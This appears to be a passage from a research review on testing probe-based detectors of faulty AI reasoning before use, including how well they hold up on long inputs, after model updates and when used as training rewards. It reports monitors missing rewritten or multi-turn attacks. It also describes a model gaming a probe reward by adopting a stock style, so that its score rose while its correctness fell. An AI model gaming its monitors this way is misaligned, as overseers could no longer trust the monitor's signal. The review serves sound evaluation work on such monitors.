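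A missing step isn't always a fault either. If the memo concludes, on good grounds, that the city has no legal power to charge drivers, it doesn't need to discuss exemptions for residents. A rubric that requires this discussion would penalise the memo unfairly. Nagl found no study that had tested model graders on alternative solutions or follow-on errors, so we can infer little from the graders' agreement figures about how they handle these cases.

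Some evidence suggests that model graders would have trouble with legitimate disagreement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 models with three examiners on Thai bar-exam essays. According to Nagl's summary, where the grading rules gave no guidance, 22 of the models scored in or near the range of the majority of examiners, and none reproduced the defensible minority view. Labels from such graders could teach a detector to flag unusual positions instead of bad reasoning.

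Researchers would do better to give each memo separate labels for whether its factual claims are true, whether its reasons support its recommendation, and whether a competent expert could defend that recommendation. They could then report an AUROC for each label. A puzzle-trained detector seems to have the best chance with the second label, because puzzle steps also either follow from what came before or don't. The traffic memo would still be a hard case, because it is internally consistent and its flaw is that it leaves out a metro line.

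## Tests a puzzle-trained detector should pass before use

A city that uses a model to write transport memos might want to run a puzzle-trained detector on each memo. High accuracy on new puzzles would not justify this, because memos differ from puzzles in their inputs, their faults and what counts as a correct answer. Seven tests would give the city a better basis for deciding.

| Step | Failure it guards against | Pass condition |
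|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision the score will drive | A good AUROC that is no use for the decision | Written limits on missed faults and false alarms |
| 2. Hold out whole domains | A probe that works only on its training puzzles | The required AUROC on every held-out domain, including some that aren't puzzles |
| 3. Compare with external baselines | A probe that adds nothing to length, wording or difficulty | A lead over the best baseline of at least the margin fixed in advance |
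| 4. Test on judged samples of the target work | A probe that finds only the faults a program can check | Enough confirmed faults caught, overall and for each main type |
| 5. Fix the threshold and check calibration on that work | A threshold that flags far too much or too little | Both error rates within the limits on fresh samples, and predicted shares of faulty work close to the observed ones |
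| 6. Rewrite inputs but keep the reasoning | A probe that responds to style or layout | Both error rates still within the limits |
| 7. Repeat after every model update | A probe that no longer fits the model | The updated model passes steps 3 to 6 |

Holding out domains and comparing baselines come first because these tests require only answer keys. People then need to judge memos only for a detector that has passed them. The city should set every limit before seeing any results, since people may be tempted to relax a limit that a detector has narrowly missed.

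### What a flag is worth

Suppose 2% of the memos are faulty, and the detector catches 80% of the faulty ones but also flags 5% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 memos, 20 are faulty and the detector flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound memos. Only 16 of the 65 flags, or about 25%, are correct. In general,

share of flags that are correct = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of work that is faulty, c is the share of faults caught and f is the false-alarm rate. Catching 90% of the faults instead of 80% would raise the result only to 27%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%. When faults are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most, and two detectors with the same AUROC can differ a lot in how many faults they catch at a low false-alarm rate.

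Whether 25% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A reviewer who reads the 65 flagged memos finds 16 of the 20 faulty ones, while reading 65 random memos would find about one. But if the city automatically withholds every flagged memo, it withholds 49 sound memos to stop 16 faulty ones.

### Held-out domains and baselines

A random split of puzzles leaves the same kinds of puzzle in the training and test data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used a stricter split for probes that detect harmful requests. The prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, as in "how to kill a Python process" and "how to kill a person". Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, kept each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, and tested every probe on a group absent from its training data.

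Even this split was too easy. On the held-out groups, the probes for four models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a collection by other authors, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. For one model, the probe's lead shrank from 0.18 to 0.03. Testing a puzzle-trained detector on a new type of logic grid is like testing these probes on a held-out group, so the detector should also be tested on code, factual answers and other material unrelated to puzzles.

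A good margin to require over baselines is the 0.05 AUROC that Subhnil and colleagues set in advance, along with a 95% interval for the lead that excludes zero. One of their classifiers used transcoder features to separate problems beyond the model's ability from problems it got wrong at a single step. It passed on the 8-billion-parameter model with a lead of 0.055 and failed on the 4-billion-parameter model with a lead of 0.049. These leads are practically the same, so the difference in outcome means little, but the rule still stops researchers from treating any lead, however small, as a success.

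### From short inputs to long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind prepared probes for its Gemini models. The findings informed the probes that Google later deployed for users. These probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, not for reasoning. But the researchers found that real inputs can be far longer than the training examples, a problem that a puzzle-trained detector would also face.

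Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. They created long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or inside a large amount of harmless code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
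|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10% | 88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, using only the highest-scoring tokens | 8% | 0% | 44% |
| Attention, using the highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 20 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 1.1, and a threshold of 0 catches the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost −1, so the same threshold misses it. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues selected the version with ten-token windows for their further tests.

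All five probes performed similarly on short attacks, so a team that tested only short attacks could easily have chosen a probe that missed 88% or more of the long ones. Similarly, an agent that researches and writes a memo may produce a very long trace with one bad inference. A test on short puzzles would not show whether a detector could find that inference, or how often it would flag long but sound work.

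The selected probe passed the length test but still missed 26% of attacks that emerged over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

The Gemini work also shows how to match a threshold to a decision. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack a weight of 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate cybersecurity question a weight of 2. They then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on data from a different distribution than the test set. A city could weight errors on memos the same way, though it would probably choose very different weights.

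### How many memos people must judge

Suppose people have confirmed 60 faulty memos and the detector flagged 48 of them, or 80%. The standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) = 0.052

If a detector catches 80% of 60 faults, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about ±10 percentage points, so the true catch rate could plausibly be 70% or 90%. If only 20 of the faults are of some type, such as ignoring the main objection, the interval for that type is about ±18 points at the same catch rate. Noisy labels widen these intervals further.

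Comparing the detector with a baseline is even harder. With 60 faulty memos and many sound ones, the confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.80 is roughly ±0.07. Scoring the same memos with both methods makes the comparison more precise, but a true lead of 0.05 could still be hard to distinguish from no lead.

At a fault rate of 2%, people would have to judge about 3,000 random memos to find 60 faulty ones, and about 12,300 to narrow the interval for the catch rate to ±5 points. If they judged only the 195 or so flagged memos among the 3,000, they would do much less work but find none of the 12 faulty memos that the detector missed. The city could judge all the flagged memos and a fifth of the rest, which would save about three-quarters of the work. It would then expect to find only two or three of the missed faults, too few to estimate the catch rate precisely.

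The threshold needs its own check on open-ended tasks, because thresholds transfer much less reliably than rankings. When Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A threshold can also perform worse than expected when the task stays the same. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise invented details in long answers, and it had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. In use, their monitoring system found only 56% to 61% of the invented details, though 85% to 88% of its flags were correct. The probe was now reading the hidden states of a further-trained model, and a second probe had to locate the details first.

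The city should therefore choose the threshold on some of the judged memos and test it on the others. If it splits the 60 faulty memos evenly, the interval for the catch rate in the test half widens to about ±14 points. It can also check calibration on the test half, but with only 30 faulty memos there, it probably shouldn't divide the scores into more than two or three groups.

### Changing the wording but not the reasoning

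A detector should give similar scores to two versions of a memo that make the same argument in different words. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe that reads which labels apply to an input scored 0.77 to 0.83 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy with its training prompt, but 0.16 to 0.73 with an adapted prompt. Adding padding of the same length also lowered its scores, so length alone may account for some of the drop.

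For this reason, it is better to change one thing at a time. One version of the memo could have new wording, another could use bullet points instead of paragraphs, and a third could add harmless background. The model should also read the original as finished text, since its hidden states may differ between reading text and writing it. Someone would also have to check that each version still makes the same argument.

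Testing that the score changes when the reasoning does matters just as much, because a detector that gave every memo the same score would be perfectly stable. In a memo about a fall in traffic, an editor could replace the sentence that mentions the new metro line as another reason for the fall with an equally long one about ticket machines. The wording would hardly change, but the argument would now be faulty, and the detector should flag it.

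### Retesting after a model update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models to detect four properties of requests, such as harmfulness and the presence of private information, then tested the unchanged probes on updated versions of those models. Storing the weights with fewer bits lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so most of the information had moved rather than disappeared. Realigning the hidden states without new labels worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

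Tsatsos found much less damage. When the probes for harmful requests were applied to further-trained versions of their models, their AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027. The choice of data may explain part of the difference, since Duan's most stable probe also used XSTest. That probe had a large drop in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for the private-information probe. Even in Tsatsos's tests, the threshold was less stable than the ranking. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts in the original models and 38% to 68% in the versions trained on another model's reasoning.

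Probes for correctness can also become outdated as a model keeps training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) applied such probes to later stages of the same model's training. One design kept an AUROC of about 0.75, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Refitting a probe may not fully restore its accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used a probe that identifies which task the prompt had paired with a given name. As the model trained on code, the original probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, and a refitted probe reached only 79%.

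Running the new model over memos that people have already judged is an easy way to check whether the probe still fits. But the new model may make different kinds of mistakes in its own memos, and people would have to judge those memos to find out.

### Ranking work for human review

The evidence a detector needs depends on how its scores will be used. Ranking memos for human review requires the least evidence, because a person still makes the decision. The ranking has to beat the baselines on judged memos, but the probabilities don't have to be accurate. Reviewers should still read a random sample of low-scoring memos, or they won't learn what the detector misses.

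A detector can also handle the clear cases and pass on only the uncertain ones for further review. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to a language model and got a lower error rate than with either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. This arrangement needs more evidence than ranking does, because nobody checks the prompts that the detector classifies as clear.

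### Stopping a run early

Interrupting a model mid-task requires evidence that the interruption helps. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate failure prediction prevents failures. Their predictor was a small language model that read an agent's steps, not a probe. It predicted failure on held-out tasks with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

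Neither method improved any of three agents on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. One agent stayed at 70% with the best setting, while another fell from 64% to 38%. Almost all the harm came from interrupting the agent in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

Let p be the share of runs that fail without interruptions, r the share of those that the interruptions rescue, and d the share of successful runs that they ruin. Then

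change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, p was 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. These values give a break-even failure rate of 82% and a predicted gain of about 4.5 points. Interruptions did help in the full test of 202 tasks, where the best setting raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot's estimate of d was rough, however, because only about five of its 50 tasks succeeded without interruptions.

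In the earlier example, the detector flagged 65 memos, of which 16 were faulty and 49 were sound. If interrupting the model repairs half of the faulty memos and spoils a fifth of the sound ones, it repairs 8 and spoils about 10, so the city would get more faulty memos than it would without a detector.

The detector's score may be more useful for choosing among finished drafts than for interrupting runs. On HotPotQA, perfect failure prediction would have raised success by 4 to 8 points if used to interrupt runs, and by 7 to 11 points if used to choose the better of two finished runs. To choose between runs, the detector has to tell good from bad attempts at the same task, which is harder than recognising difficult tasks.

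Tests should also cover what happens after the detector stops a run. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that reads the text of coding agents' runs. With a threshold meant to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 15% to 20% of the tokens used by four models. For one model, it saved 20.4%, while a rule based only on run length saved 11.4%. When the threshold was loosened to allow 25% of such runs to be stopped, restarting from scratch with the same model barely changed the success rate, from 66.6% to 66.8%. Making the stopped run's edits available to the new run raised it to 71.8%.

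### Blocking outputs and certifying them

Blocking needs stronger evidence on false alarms, because the user may lose sound work that no one has reviewed. In the example, the city would block about three sound memos for every faulty one. That is worthwhile only if releasing a faulty memo does more than three times as much harm as withholding a sound one. The false-alarm rate also has to hold on the city's own memos, including long and unusual ones.

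Certifying a memo as sound is the most demanding use, and a low score isn't enough to do it. In the example, all but 4 of the 935 unflagged memos are sound, or 99.6%, but 98% of all the memos were sound to begin with. The improvement depends on the detector catching 80% of the faults that actually occur.

A detector can catch some types of fault well and be nearly useless for others. Suppose 1% of memos leave out a crucial fact, and the detector misses 80% of these while leaving 95% of other memos unflagged. An unflagged memo then still has about a 0.84% chance of this fault, down only slightly from 1%. Such a miss rate is quite possible, since Subhnil and colleagues' probe for the larger model missed about as large a share of the traces lost at one step. Puzzles also provide no examples of some faults, such as failing to find out about a metro line, so a puzzle-trained detector has had no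 chance to learn their signatures.

People could check a sample of low-scoring memos directly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are faulty, they would have to judge about 300 and find no faults. Even if the true rate were 0.4%, they would have only about a 30% chance of finding none. A sample without faults would also tell them only about the average low-scoring memo from that model on that kind of work, not whether any particular memo is sound.

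### Training a model on the detector's score

A developer could also use the score to train the model, by rewarding work that the detector rates as sound. This tests the detector much harder, because training can favour anything that raises the score. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, is a small example. It used a very small model and Countdown, a number game like Nwadike and colleagues' but with only three or four numbers. A linear probe on the model's hidden states predicted whether a solution was correct, with an AUROC of 0.98.

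The probe worked well when Yeung and Ramaswamy used it only to rank solutions. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 55% to 67%, and 98% of the solutions in the highest-scoring half were correct. They then used the probe's score as the only reward in further training. Over 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, but the share of correct solutions fell from 57% to 32%.

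A second run, started from an earlier version of the model, suggests how this happened. By the end, every solution contained at least three of seven stock features, such as numbered steps or the phrase "step by step", compared with 15% of solutions when the model had trained on a program's verdicts instead. The probe had evidently learned to detect a style that usually went with correct answers, and the new model used that style without solving the problem. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest training the probe on solutions rewritten in neutral prose, but they did not test this.

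Multiplying the probe's score by the program's verdict prevented the collapse, because a wrong solution could then get only a very low score. This fix isn't available for policy memos, which have no program to check them.

Rewards from probes can work. Prasad and colleagues used them to train a 12-billion-parameter model to retract or correct invented details in its answers. The full system produced 58% fewer of these details than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the model inventing less, and the rest came from corrections made while it wrote. The probes read the hidden states of a fixed copy of the original model, which may have made the reward harder to exploit. In the Countdown project, Yeung and Ramaswamy kept replacing the copy with the latest version of the model. The projects also differed in task, model size and the other checks in the reward, so we can't tell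 which difference mattered.

Prasad and colleagues used the same language model to label the probes' training data and grade most of the results, although they also checked samples by hand. If the probes had learned some of that model's mistakes, the grades might not have shown it. A city that trained its memo writer on a detector's score would therefore need new judgements from people who had not labelled the detector's training data. In the number game, the probe's score kept rising even though the program's verdicts showed the problem.
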